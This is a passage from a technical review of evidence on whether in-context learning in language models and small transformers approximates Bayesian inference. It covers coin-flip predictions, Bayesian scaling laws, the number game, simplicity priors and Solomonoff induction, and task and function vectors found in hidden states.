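| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Adding flips to the prompt reduces the error from a bad prior but not the error from forgetting. For a fair coin and a γ of 0.88, the prediction would typically be off by 13 percentage points however many flips the prompt contained, while the ordinary Bayesian predictor is typically off by 5 points after 100 flips. Forgetting could be sensible in this experiment because the coin changed halfway through. The fitted values therefore don't show how much the same models would forget if the coin stayed the same.

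A forgetful predictor also shows why one test is not enough. Suppose its counts are 6 for heads and 4 for tails, and γ is 0.5. It predicts heads with probability 0.6, then 4/6 if the next flip is heads and 3/6 if it is tails. Weighted by the predicted probabilities of heads and tails, these average to 0.6. The same holds for any counts and any γ, so this predictor has the martingale property. But because recent flips count for more, it is not exchangeable, and its uncertainty stops shrinking.

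More recent results show errors that are harder to attribute to the prior. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their predictions with the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2). The predictions moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 flips, any prior that gives reasonable weight to moderately biased coins leads to a prediction near 0.75. Overshooting is therefore an error of updating, unless the model expects only extreme coins. The smaller models also gave different predictions when they received the same flips in a single prompt.

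In another task, the models read film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A Bayesian predictor averages over the types, so its predictions improve as it identifies the type more accurately. The comparison slightly favors the Bayesian predictor, which had the full distribution of ratings, while the models received only each type's average rating for every film.

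Evidence on the most capable models is thinner, partly because developers seldom release their full output probabilities. Dalal and colleagues tested frontier models on choosing between classes of function and found qualitatively Bayesian behavior, with errors about 55 times as large as those of a small transformer trained for the task. They consider this figure rough because they had to estimate the frontier models' predictions from the five most probable tokens or from a few samples. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, most of the language models closely matched the ideal predictor on linear regression only when they could reason before answering. A model that reasons in writing may work out the Bayesian answer explicitly, rather than through the implicit inference that Xie and colleagues proposed.

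### The shape of the learning curve

Bayes' rule also predicts how performance should improve with the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for this curve. Let ρₘ be the prior of task m, and Pₘ the probability that task m gives to each example. After n examples, the posterior of each task is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ. Averaging the tasks' predictions with these weights gives

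P(next example) = [sum over m of ρₘ × Pₘⁿ⁺¹] / [sum over m of ρₘ × Pₘⁿ]

The formula treats all examples as equally informative. Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.01 and gives each example a probability of 0.8, and its only competitor gives each example 0.2. Each example then multiplies the odds for the right task by four.

| Examples | Posterior of the right task | Probability of the next example |
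|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

The curve is flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off. A lower prior delays the rise but doesn't change the final level. To fit real curves, Arora and colleagues replaced n with K × n, where K measures how much the model learns from each example. They compared this law with three formulas that aren't derived from Bayes' rule, first on transformers trained on the GINC corpus of Xie and colleagues and then on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The table gives each formula's typical error as a share of the average probability.

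| Formula | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic curve | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

The Bayesian law predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning better than the other formulas did. Its fitted parameters also made sense on GINC, where it recovered roughly equal priors for the five concepts and a higher K for longer examples. On the language models, most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but do not prove it, because other formulas fit equally well.

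A good fit also does not require the model to follow Bayes' rule exactly. K allows for examples that contain several tokens, but it can equally compensate for a model that systematically gives evidence too much or too little weight, as in the coin experiments. And because each curve averages over many prompts, a good fit does not show whether the order of the examples matters.

### Small networks with exactly known answers

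The closest agreement with Bayes' rule comes from small networks trained on tasks whose posterior the experimenters can calculate. Agarwal and colleagues call such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, the network sees input-output pairs from a random bijection on 20 symbols and predicts the output for a new input. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections, so the network can't have memorized them. In another, each prompt gives the probability tables of a new five-state hidden Markov model, followed by the symbols it produced. The ideal predictor has to keep updating the probability of each hidden state.

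The main measure was the difference in entropy, in bits, between the network's prediction and the exact one. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and two quite different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also checked the full distributions of the transformers and found close agreement. They compared four designs of similar size:

| Network | Error on bijections | Error on hidden Markov models |
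|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba (a state-space model) | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| Feedforward network without attention | 1.85 | 0.40 |

A transformer tuned for the second task reduced its error to 0.00008 bits on sequences as long as those used in training. On sequences two and a half times as long, the error rose to 0.029 bits, still low enough to suggest that the network had learned a general way of updating and not just a calculation for one length.

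Small transformers can also pick up a prior from the prompt. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) gave a transformer prompts with 20 related regression datasets before the one to be predicted. The coefficients in all the datasets varied around a common mean, which differed between prompts. The transformer's predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian calculation that first inferred this mean and then used it as part of the prior. When the mean lay outside the range used in training and the prompt had few examples of the new task, the transformer did better than the calculation, whose prior excluded such means. It did so by departing from the Bayesian predictor for its training data.

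These experiments show that transformers can produce nearly exact Bayesian predictions after training on the right mixture of tasks. They provide less evidence about models trained on web text, where nobody knows the mixture. A correct output also does not by itself show how the network computed it. On the bijection task, a network can get the exact answer by ruling out the outputs already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest. It can do this without representing any bijection, and the LSTM's success suggests that the task requires little more than a list of used outputs.

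The hidden Markov task is better evidence that a network computes a posterior, because no such shortcut is apparent. To match the exact predictions on new tables, the network must track something equivalent to the probabilities of the five hidden states. The evidence for pretrained language models is more ambiguous. Chlon and colleagues changed Qwen2.5-7B's predictions for a sequence of two symbols by transplanting internal activity from a prompt with different counts of those symbols. The counts determine the posterior when the prior is fixed, but a predictor that used only raw frequencies would need them too.

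## Which hypothesis wins when several fit the examples

Examples usually fit more than one rule. Twenty pairs that fit "double the number" can also fit "double the number, unless it is above a million". Which rule wins depends on their likelihoods and, where these are equal, on their priors.

### The number game and the size principle

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied how people choose between rules. Eight subjects played a game in which a computer program accepts some numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. They saw a few accepted numbers and rated how likely the program was to accept others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the rule was "powers of two", although "even numbers" also fits. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings.

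Tenenbaum explains this with the *size principle*. If the program picks its examples at random from the numbers that the rule accepts, each one has a probability of 1/|h|, where |h| is how many numbers rule h accepts. For n examples that all fit the rule,

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

Suppose the examples are 16, 32 and 2. Between 1 and 100 there are 7 powers of two (counting 1) and 50 even numbers, so

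P(16, 32, 2 | powers of two) = (1/7)³ = 1/343, or about 0.003

P(16, 32, 2 | even numbers) = (1/50)³ = 1/125,000, or 0.000008

The examples are 364 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", because "powers of two" spreads its probability over fewer numbers. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be an unlikely coincidence that all three examples were powers of two. The table shows how quickly this advantage grows if these are the only two candidates. The last two columns give the probability that the program also accepts 12, which is even but not a power of two.

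| Examples | Advantage of "powers of two" | Probability for 12, equal priors | Probability for 12, "even numbers" ten times as probable at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12% | 58% |
| 2 | 51 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 3 | 364 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2,603 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The size principle is not enough by itself to select a sensible hypothesis. The rule "only 2, 16 and 32" has a likelihood of 1/27, about thirteen times that of "powers of two", so it can lose only if its prior is much lower. Tenenbaum's model leaves out such arbitrary sets. Its 5,083 hypotheses are 33 mathematical properties and all 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers, and each group gets half the prior.

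The intervals explain why people sometimes judge by similarity. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the interval from 16 to 23 is only (10/8)⁴ ≈ 2.4 times as likely to have produced the examples as the interval from 15 to 24. So many intervals keep some weight, and averaging over them gives probabilities that decline with distance from the examples. The full model accounted for 91% of the variance in the subjects' ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle and 47% for a version that used only the smallest fitting rule.

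The principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and then reports whether each one fits, 16 is certain to get a "yes" under both rules, so the smaller rule has no advantage. Most prompts work this way, since the user chooses the inputs. A narrower rule can still gain an advantage from the outputs. In the earlier worked example, the rotation did so because it predicted one output where the bijections allowed many.

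### Language models in the number game

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on the number game. It also introduced a version with cities, where Austin, Dallas and Houston could be a sample of Texan cities or of American ones. The paper examined whether the models' answers moved towards the smallest rule that fit as the number of examples rose from one to four.

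With a plain prompt, they mostly did not. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" to 85% of the questions about numbers, while people answered "yes" to 24%. GPT-4o came slightly closer to the smallest rule with three or four examples. Its errors can't be due to not knowing the numbers' properties, because it was almost always right when the researchers asked directly whether a number had some property.

The researchers then tried two prompts that made the hypotheses explicit. One contained two worked answers that named a rule and applied it. The other listed each number's properties (64, for example, is even, a perfect square and a power of two). With this list, GPT-4o's answers in the number game closely resembled people's, and the worked answers had a similar effect. The other models benefited less consistently. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can favor specific rules if they have explicit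 access to the candidates.

A model could also use the list of properties as a shortcut, accepting a number only if it has every property that the examples share. Each new example removes some accidental shared properties, so the answers would approach the smallest rule without the model comparing probabilities.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found the opposite error in o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. After a single example, o1-mini accepted little besides that example. Among several variants of Tenenbaum's model, the one that best fitted its answers ignores priors and uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. For the single example 16, that hypothesis is the interval containing only 16, so this variant doesn't generalize at all. The same variant fitted people's answers worst. With four examples, o1-mini was about as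 close to the Bayesian model as people were.

Their human data, which came from a much larger study than Tenenbaum's, are less favorable to the size principle. Removing it from the standard model slightly improved the fit to people's answers. The principle describes what an ideal predictor should do with random examples, and people may follow it less closely than the original experiment suggested.

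### A preference for simple classes of rules

The same reasoning applies to whole classes of rules. In an order-1 Markov chain, the next symbol depends on the previous symbol, and in an order-3 chain it depends on the previous three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores the two older symbols, so the larger class always fits at least as well. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva et al., 2025) trained a transformer on equal numbers of order-1 and order-3 chains. The transformer used only the previous symbol on new order-1 sequences and the previous three on new order-3 sequences.

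For a long sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the evidence for order s is approximately

log P(sequence | order s) ≈ log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain − [Vˢ(V − 1)/2] × log T

The second term is the penalty for spreading the prior over more possible chains. For a sequence of 300 symbols from an alphabet of three, the penalty is 17 nats for an order-1 chain and 154 nats for an order-3 chain. The order-3 chain therefore has to fit the sequence at least 137 nats better to win.

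Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression with ten inputs, where half the training tasks used only the first five. With five to nine examples of a five-input task, a solution with five coefficients and one with ten can both fit perfectly. The network's predictions followed the five-coefficient solution.

But a network trained only on order-3 chains did not show this preference. It used the last three symbols even on order-1 sequences, where only the last symbol helps predict the next. The preference for simple rules evidently came from the simple tasks in the training mixture.

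They also gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three other bits. On strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit. This is only partly explained by there being fewer copying rules than majority rules. If the two classes were equally probable beforehand, each copying rule would have two to five times the prior probability of each majority rule. GPT-4 may also expect copying more often because it is common in text.

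### When the network cannot compute the evidence

Dalal and colleagues tested the choice between classes more precisely, because they could calculate the exact answer. Besides rotations, they used *involutions*, which swap symbols in pairs, so an involution that maps 4 to 9 also maps 9 to 4. They required every symbol to have a partner, which leaves about two million involutions of sixteen symbols, compared with 21 trillion bijections.

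Most examples provide little evidence about whether a function is an involution. With equal priors on an involution and an arbitrary bijection, the pairs 4 -> 9 and 12 -> 1 raise the probability of an involution only to 0.55. The pair 9 -> 4 then raises it to 0.95, because an involution that maps 4 to 9 must map 9 to 4, while an arbitrary bijection would do so only one time in fourteen.

The researchers trained transformers with 2.8 million weights on several such choices. They used ordinary numbers as tokens in one version and renamed the symbols at random for every sequence in another. The table gives the average error in the entropy of the predictions, in bits.

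| Classes to choose between | Ordinary numbers | Symbols renamed each time |
|---|---|---|
| Involutions or all bijections | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involutions or 3-cycles (symbols rotate in groups of three) | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Rotations or all bijections | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a constant (modulo 17) or all bijections | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Rules of the form ax + b (modulo 17) or all bijections | 1.11 | also failed (no figure given) |

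The networks came within about 0.01 bits of the exact answer on involutions, regardless of how the symbols were named. They also distinguished involutions from 3-cycles, although neither class contains the other. This choice is fairly easy, because looking up one earlier output as a new input settles it.

Renaming the symbols made networks perform very poorly on choices that require arithmetic. In the rotation task, each prompt began with a key that gave the order of the symbols, but a network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits. The error was only 0.009 bits when the researchers kept the same arbitrary names throughout training, so the difficulty comes from the changing meanings. A separate network learned to use the key to translate symbols into numbers perfectly. Another, which had to translate a symbol and then add to the resulting number, was right only 18.6% of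 the time.

The networks failed on rules of the form ax + b even with ordinary numbers, and a network nine times as large did no better. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations, so a better method might succeed. Still, the networks predicted almost as if these classes did not exist, although the classes made up half of the training tasks. A network's effective hypothesis space therefore depends on both the training mixture and whether the network can compute what distinguishes the hypotheses.

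Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five commercial frontier models from 2024 and 2025. Entropy errors ranged from 0.55 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.07 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o came closest to the right probability for the class, with an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.004 for the small transformer. They warn that the comparison is unequal because they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities and because the small transformer had trained on exactly this kind of task.

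The exact answer also assumes a prior probability of 50% that the function is an involution, but the prompt for the commercial models specified only that it was a bijection. A perfect Bayesian that started at 1% would reach 15% after the three pairs above, not 95%, and this test would count the difference as an error. The results therefore show that the models started from a different prior or updated badly, but not which.

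### Smooth and rough functions

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, so a prediction between the points depends on how smooth the predictor expects the curve to be. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how smooth language models expect curves to be. They drew functions from *Gaussian processes*, which are priors over functions. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how closely the outputs of neighboring inputs agree. One kernel they used gives perfectly smooth curves, and another gives curves jagged at every scale.

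Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights received up to 49 examples of each function. Their errors approached those of the ideal predictor for each kernel and were well below those of a method that copies the output of the nearest input. To infer which kinds of functions the models tend to predict, the researchers calculated how probable the models' predictions were under each kernel. The predictions were most probable under the roughest kernel for functions of one input, an intermediate kernel for two inputs, and the smoothest kernel for three or four.

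Akata and colleagues explain why the first of these findings is doubtful. A rough kernel allows a wider range of outputs, so it penalizes inaccurate predictions less. For example, a prediction that is off by 1 is about 450 times as probable under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 as under one with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their test made even an ideal predictor with a smooth prior appear to have a rough one. After a correction, smoother kernels fitted the language models better in some cases, though the models' priors still seemed to favor functions that vary over short distances.

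Further training can change a model's prior over functions, even if the prior's original shape is uncertain. After fine-tuning on smooth functions, the 8-billion-weight model's predictions became more probable under smooth kernels, and its errors on new smooth functions fell.

### Which parts of a rule a model can state

A model could predict well by averaging over many rules instead of settling on one. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) took four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights and compared their predictions with the rules they stated when asked. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. The hidden rule set conditions on at most four attributes and required all of the conditions, at least one, or some minimum number to hold. Each prompt contained 100 or 200 labeled examples, which the researchers had checked were enough to identify the rule.

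The models' direct predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time. When the researchers applied the rules the models had stated to the same questions, the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. No model ever named exactly the right attributes. On average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes, which is nearly all of them. They also tended to allow too many levels for the attributes they identified correctly, and to set the minimum number of conditions too high.

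Telling the models which attributes mattered let them recover 19% to 84% of the rules that required every condition, but none of the other rules. Adding the correct levels raised recovery to 81% to 100% for rules that required all conditions or at least one. That result means little, because the attributes and levels together are the whole rule in those cases. Adding one wrong level to each attribute reduced recovery in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type, even though the examples in the prompt contradicted the wrong levels. The models apparently relied on the description without checking it against the examples.

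Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion weights to state rules as well as predict labels. It correctly stated 97% of new rules of the type it had practiced and at least 94% for each of the two other types. Stating a rule is a separate skill that models can learn, so a wrong statement is weak evidence about how a model makes its predictions.

### Short descriptions and Solomonoff induction

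One proposed prior, which could be used for any problem, halves a rule's probability for every bit added to its shortest description. There is some evidence in models' predictions that they prefer rules with short descriptions, although stated rules that list nearly every attribute hardly suggest this preference.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* applies the idea to coin flips. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of n flips a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The hypothesis that a given pattern produced the sequence gets a prior of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the pattern's Kolmogorov complexity (the length in bits of its shortest program). Suppose that K is 12 for "repeat heads, tails, tails" and that "pattern" and "fair coin" are otherwise equally plausible. After 9 flips that fit the pattern, the odds are 8 to 1 for the coin. They are even after 12 flips and 8 to 1 for the pattern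 after 15.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* found similar switches in GPT-3.5. When asked whether a repeating sequence was random, the model at first answered with high confidence that it was, then changed its answer abruptly as the sequence grew. When generating flips, it moved from random-looking sequences to repeating the pattern. The paper interprets these sharp changes as a sign that the model uses a single hypothesis at a time. However, sharp changes alone can't distinguish this from averaging over hypotheses, because a predictor that averages over the two hypotheses in the example above would move from 11% to 89% confidence in the pattern within six flips.

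*Solomonoff induction* extends this prior to all sequences. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) describes it as a Bayesian mixture of every computable probability distribution, with more weight on simpler ones. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the total expected squared error is at most proportional to the length of the shortest description of that process, however long the sequence. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, but Young and Witbrock hypothesize that transformers approximate it better than any other existing method.

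Training to minimize next-token loss might push networks in this direction. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) shows that the total next-token loss over a sequence equals the sequence's compressed length when the compression uses a predictor that learns as it goes. To keep this total low, the predictor must fit the data well and find a good rule early. In the coin example, a predictor with the 12-bit prior loses about 12 bits before it assigns the pattern high probability and almost nothing afterwards. Rules with longer descriptions add more loss before they are learned, so minimizing the loss also limits complexity.

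Part of the preference for simpler hypotheses may come from the design of the network. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) found that GPT-2 with random weights generates simpler sequences than chance would, and that the trained model prefers them more strongly. However, a network can generate repetitive text without weighing hypotheses by their length.

A more direct test is to run randomly chosen programs and have a language model predict their output. On 10,000 binary sequences made this way, GPT-2 models trained only on ordinary text came close to a transformer trained on such sequences. Both did much better than methods that predict from the last few symbols. But the specialized transformer had received only about a tenth of its usual training, and larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. Short programs also tend to produce repetitive output,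 which a model can predict by copying.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that there is no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction. The theory also predicts little about short prompts, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains that switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, so the choice matters less as data accumulate. But a difference of only 20 bits changes a prior by a factor of a million, which is more than a few examples can usually overcome. Predicting which rule a language model will choose after three examples would require knowing which descriptions are short for that model, which depends largely on its training data.

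## What the network's internal activity shows about selection

A model's outputs seldom show how it computed them, so researchers also record and change the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt. If demonstrations select a task, some of these numbers should identify the task, and changing them should make the model perform a different one.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

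In a transformer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) that each layer's attention and feedforward blocks update. After the final layer, the hidden state of the last token determines the prediction.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether a single hidden state can replace the demonstrations. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model should answer "Yellow". The researchers first replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", ran the model and copied the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer, which they called a *task vector*. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The task vector could not contain the answer for corn because it came from a prompt without "Corn".

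On 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. With neither the vector nor the demonstrations, the models reached only 10% to 20%. An inserted vector could also override the demonstrations. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

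Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They gave GPT-J prompts in which the example answers were shuffled, so the examples no longer followed a consistent rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. After testing all 448 heads, they took the ten with the largest effects and summed their average outputs for a task to get a *function vector*. They added this vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network.

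| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Examples with shuffled outputs | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Examples with shuffled outputs | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These averages cover six tasks and include only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restored. Vectors from lists of word pairs also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was 'The word "x" means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions with the right antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

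A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for plurals directly into token probabilities, plural nouns were the most probable. But when they built a new vector for antonyms that matched only the original's top 100 tokens, it reached 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the original.

They also tried to combine tasks by adding and subtracting vectors. To get a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "name the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations of the combined task. The same method failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for demonstrations. This partly supports the combination view, since some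 tasks, but not all, evidently have separable parts.

### What a task vector implies

The selection view predicts vectors of this kind. Most of the capitals the model names do not appear in the demonstrations, so its knowledge of them must come from the weights. The vector only has to indicate which knowledge to use.

However, a network could also summarize a newly learned rule in a vector. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), ridge regression gave a slope of 1.33. If a network calculated this slope and held it in its hidden state, copying it into another prompt would transfer the rule, even though the network had never seen that slope in training. Hendel and colleagues call the first half of the process a "learning algorithm" that turns demonstrations into parameters. The circuit that Gibson and colleagues found for memorized Markov chains could also estimate new ones when it was large enough.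 More informative evidence comes from how the vector changes as examples accumulate, and from where the vectors for new tasks lie relative to those for familiar ones.

### How separate demonstrations add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each demonstration contributes to a function vector. (This is a different group from the one that tested networks on unfamiliar families of functions.) They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and simple word tasks. To isolate a demonstration, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and recorded the resulting vector. They then fitted the vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

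whole vector ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights could depend on a demonstration's position but had to be the same for every prompt in a batch. On average, the weighted sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Inserting the weighted sum into prompts without demonstrations also reproduced most of the real vector's effect.

A Bayesian predictor's log odds and a step of gradient descent are also sums with one term per demonstration, so this result fits both accounts. The accounts differ in how much weight each demonstration should get. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed an attention layer that performs gradient descent, in which a demonstration gets more weight if its input resembles the new input. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that form the function vector instead give more weight to demonstrations that show which task is intended. For example, "put -> put" fits both "past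 tense" and "copy the word", while "go -> went" fits only "past tense".

In one test with past tenses, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. In the intact model, these three received 61% of the attention paid to demonstrations. When the researchers stopped the demonstrations from exchanging information, that share fell to 32%, about what three of ten would receive if attention were spread evenly. Further tests showed that exchanging information improved the function vector mainly through the queries and keys, which direct attention, and less consistently through the values.

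This is the direction that Bayes' rule requires, because an example that fits two rules equally well leaves their odds unchanged. The result does not show that the weights are the right size. In ordinary prompts without ambiguous examples, later demonstrations received more attention than earlier ones, which Bayes' rule does not justify if order is irrelevant. This bias may partly explain why order affected the results of earlier experiments.

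### Task vectors weighted by the posterior

For language models, nobody can calculate the exact posterior to compare with the hidden states. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* therefore uses small transformers trained on rolls of biased dice, noisy linear regression or Markov chains with six states. In the first experiments, each network had three training tasks, such as three particular dice. The paper defines the task vector of task k as

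θₖ = limit, as t grows, of (average hidden state at position t in task k − average hidden state at position t over all tasks)

It then proposes that the hidden state at any position is approximately

overall average + sum over k of βₖθₖ + vector for the current token

where the weights βₖ are at least zero, sum to one and match the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

This proposal combines four conditions. Late in a sequence, the hidden state must depend only on the task and the current token, and it must be the sum of a separate vector for each. Earlier in the sequence, the task part must be a weighted mix of the task vectors, and the weights must follow Bayes' rule.

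For example, three equally common dice could have task vectors at the corners of a triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first die shows a six half the time, and each of the others shows one a quarter of the time. Before any rolls, each die has a weight of 1/3, so the weighted average of the vectors is at the center of the triangle, (0, 0). One six changes the weights to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which moves the average to (0.25, 0). After three sixes, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average is at (0.7, 0), most of the way to the first corner.

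The trained networks behaved much like this. At the end of long sequences, the task and the current token together explained 92% to 99.6% of the variance in the hidden states, depending on the layer and the kind of sequence. The fitted weights closely followed the exact posterior as evidence accumulated. The weighted mix fit less well in the last layers, explaining only 60% and 52% of the variance in the last two layers of the Markov network.

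The researchers also replaced the mix with one with randomly chosen weights. The networks' predictions moved towards those of a Bayesian average with the new weights. For Markov chains, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When the researchers used the same plane but assigned its corners to the wrong tasks, the divergence was still 0.14 to 0.20, so the networks rely on the individual task vectors, not just the plane they span.

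The paper's first theorem states that a hidden state that meets the four conditions contains enough information for Bayesian prediction. Under some further assumptions, two more transformer blocks can convert this hidden state into predictions arbitrarily close to the posterior predictive. The first block looks up each task's next-token predictions given the current token and averages them with the weights βₖ. The second converts the average to the logarithmic form that the output layer needs. The theorem does not show that training produces such blocks. The construction also requires the hidden state to have at least as many dimensions as there are tasks and vocabulary tokens combined. Typical language models do not meet this requirement because their vocabularies are much larger than their hidden states.

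### A separate subspace for new tasks

In a second set of experiments, three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%. The networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when there were few rare tasks, and more like the generalizing one when there were many. For Markov chains, the change came at about 150 rare tasks. When the researchers kept the amount of training data per rare task constant, the change did not occur with up to 256 rare tasks, so the shrinking amount of data per task caused it, not the number of tasks.

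The second theorem explains why a network that generalizes cannot rely on a few task vectors. Three task vectors span only a plane, but a six-sided die has five independent probabilities. To predict well for every die, the network has to give different dice noticeably different hidden states, and a plane may not have room for them all. For some new tasks, the distance between the hidden state and the space of task vectors is therefore at least

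(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

Here d is the number of independent ways the right prediction can vary, and k is the dimension of the space that the task vectors span. The prediction error is δ, L measures how sharply predictions respond to the hidden state, and c and C are constants. With d = 5 and k = 2, the last term is C/4.7, which may be large enough to make the bound useless. With d = 20, it would be about C/1,000. The theorem guarantees a separation only when d is much larger than k, and does not give the direction.

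In trained networks with many rare tasks, the hidden states for entirely new tasks were nearly orthogonal to the plane of the three common tasks. This means little by itself, since a random vector of 128 numbers, the size used here, has on average only 2/128 of its squared length in any given plane. But early in training, the hidden states for new tasks overlapped strongly with the plane, and this overlap disappeared only in networks with many rare tasks.

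Stronger evidence comes from suppressing each component of the hidden state in the middle layers. The table gives the resulting increase in error as a share of the improvement the network normally gets from context. This share can exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component.

| Sequences | Task-vector plane suppressed: common tasks | Task-vector plane suppressed: new tasks | Orthogonal directions suppressed: common tasks | Orthogonal directions suppressed: new tasks |
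|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

One network can therefore both select a stored task and work out a new one, using different parts of its hidden state. The orthogonal directions encode running summaries of the prompt, such as how often each face of the die has come up or the ridge regression solution. A rule learned from the prompt can therefore be a vector too, as in the slope example. The generalizing predictor requires exactly these summaries, so both parts of the hidden state are compatible with Bayesian inference.

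### Where task vectors do not exist

In a fourth kind of sequence, each task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, like a longer version of "(())". The researchers scattered the brackets, in order, among random tokens, so that about a quarter of the positions held a bracket. A small transformer learned to predict these sequences almost as well as possible, but its hidden states never came to depend only on the task and recent tokens. At positions where a bracket had to match a distant one, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance in the hidden states. Taking the whole string so far into account left only about 3% of the variance unexplained, so the network was apparently keeping track of all of it.

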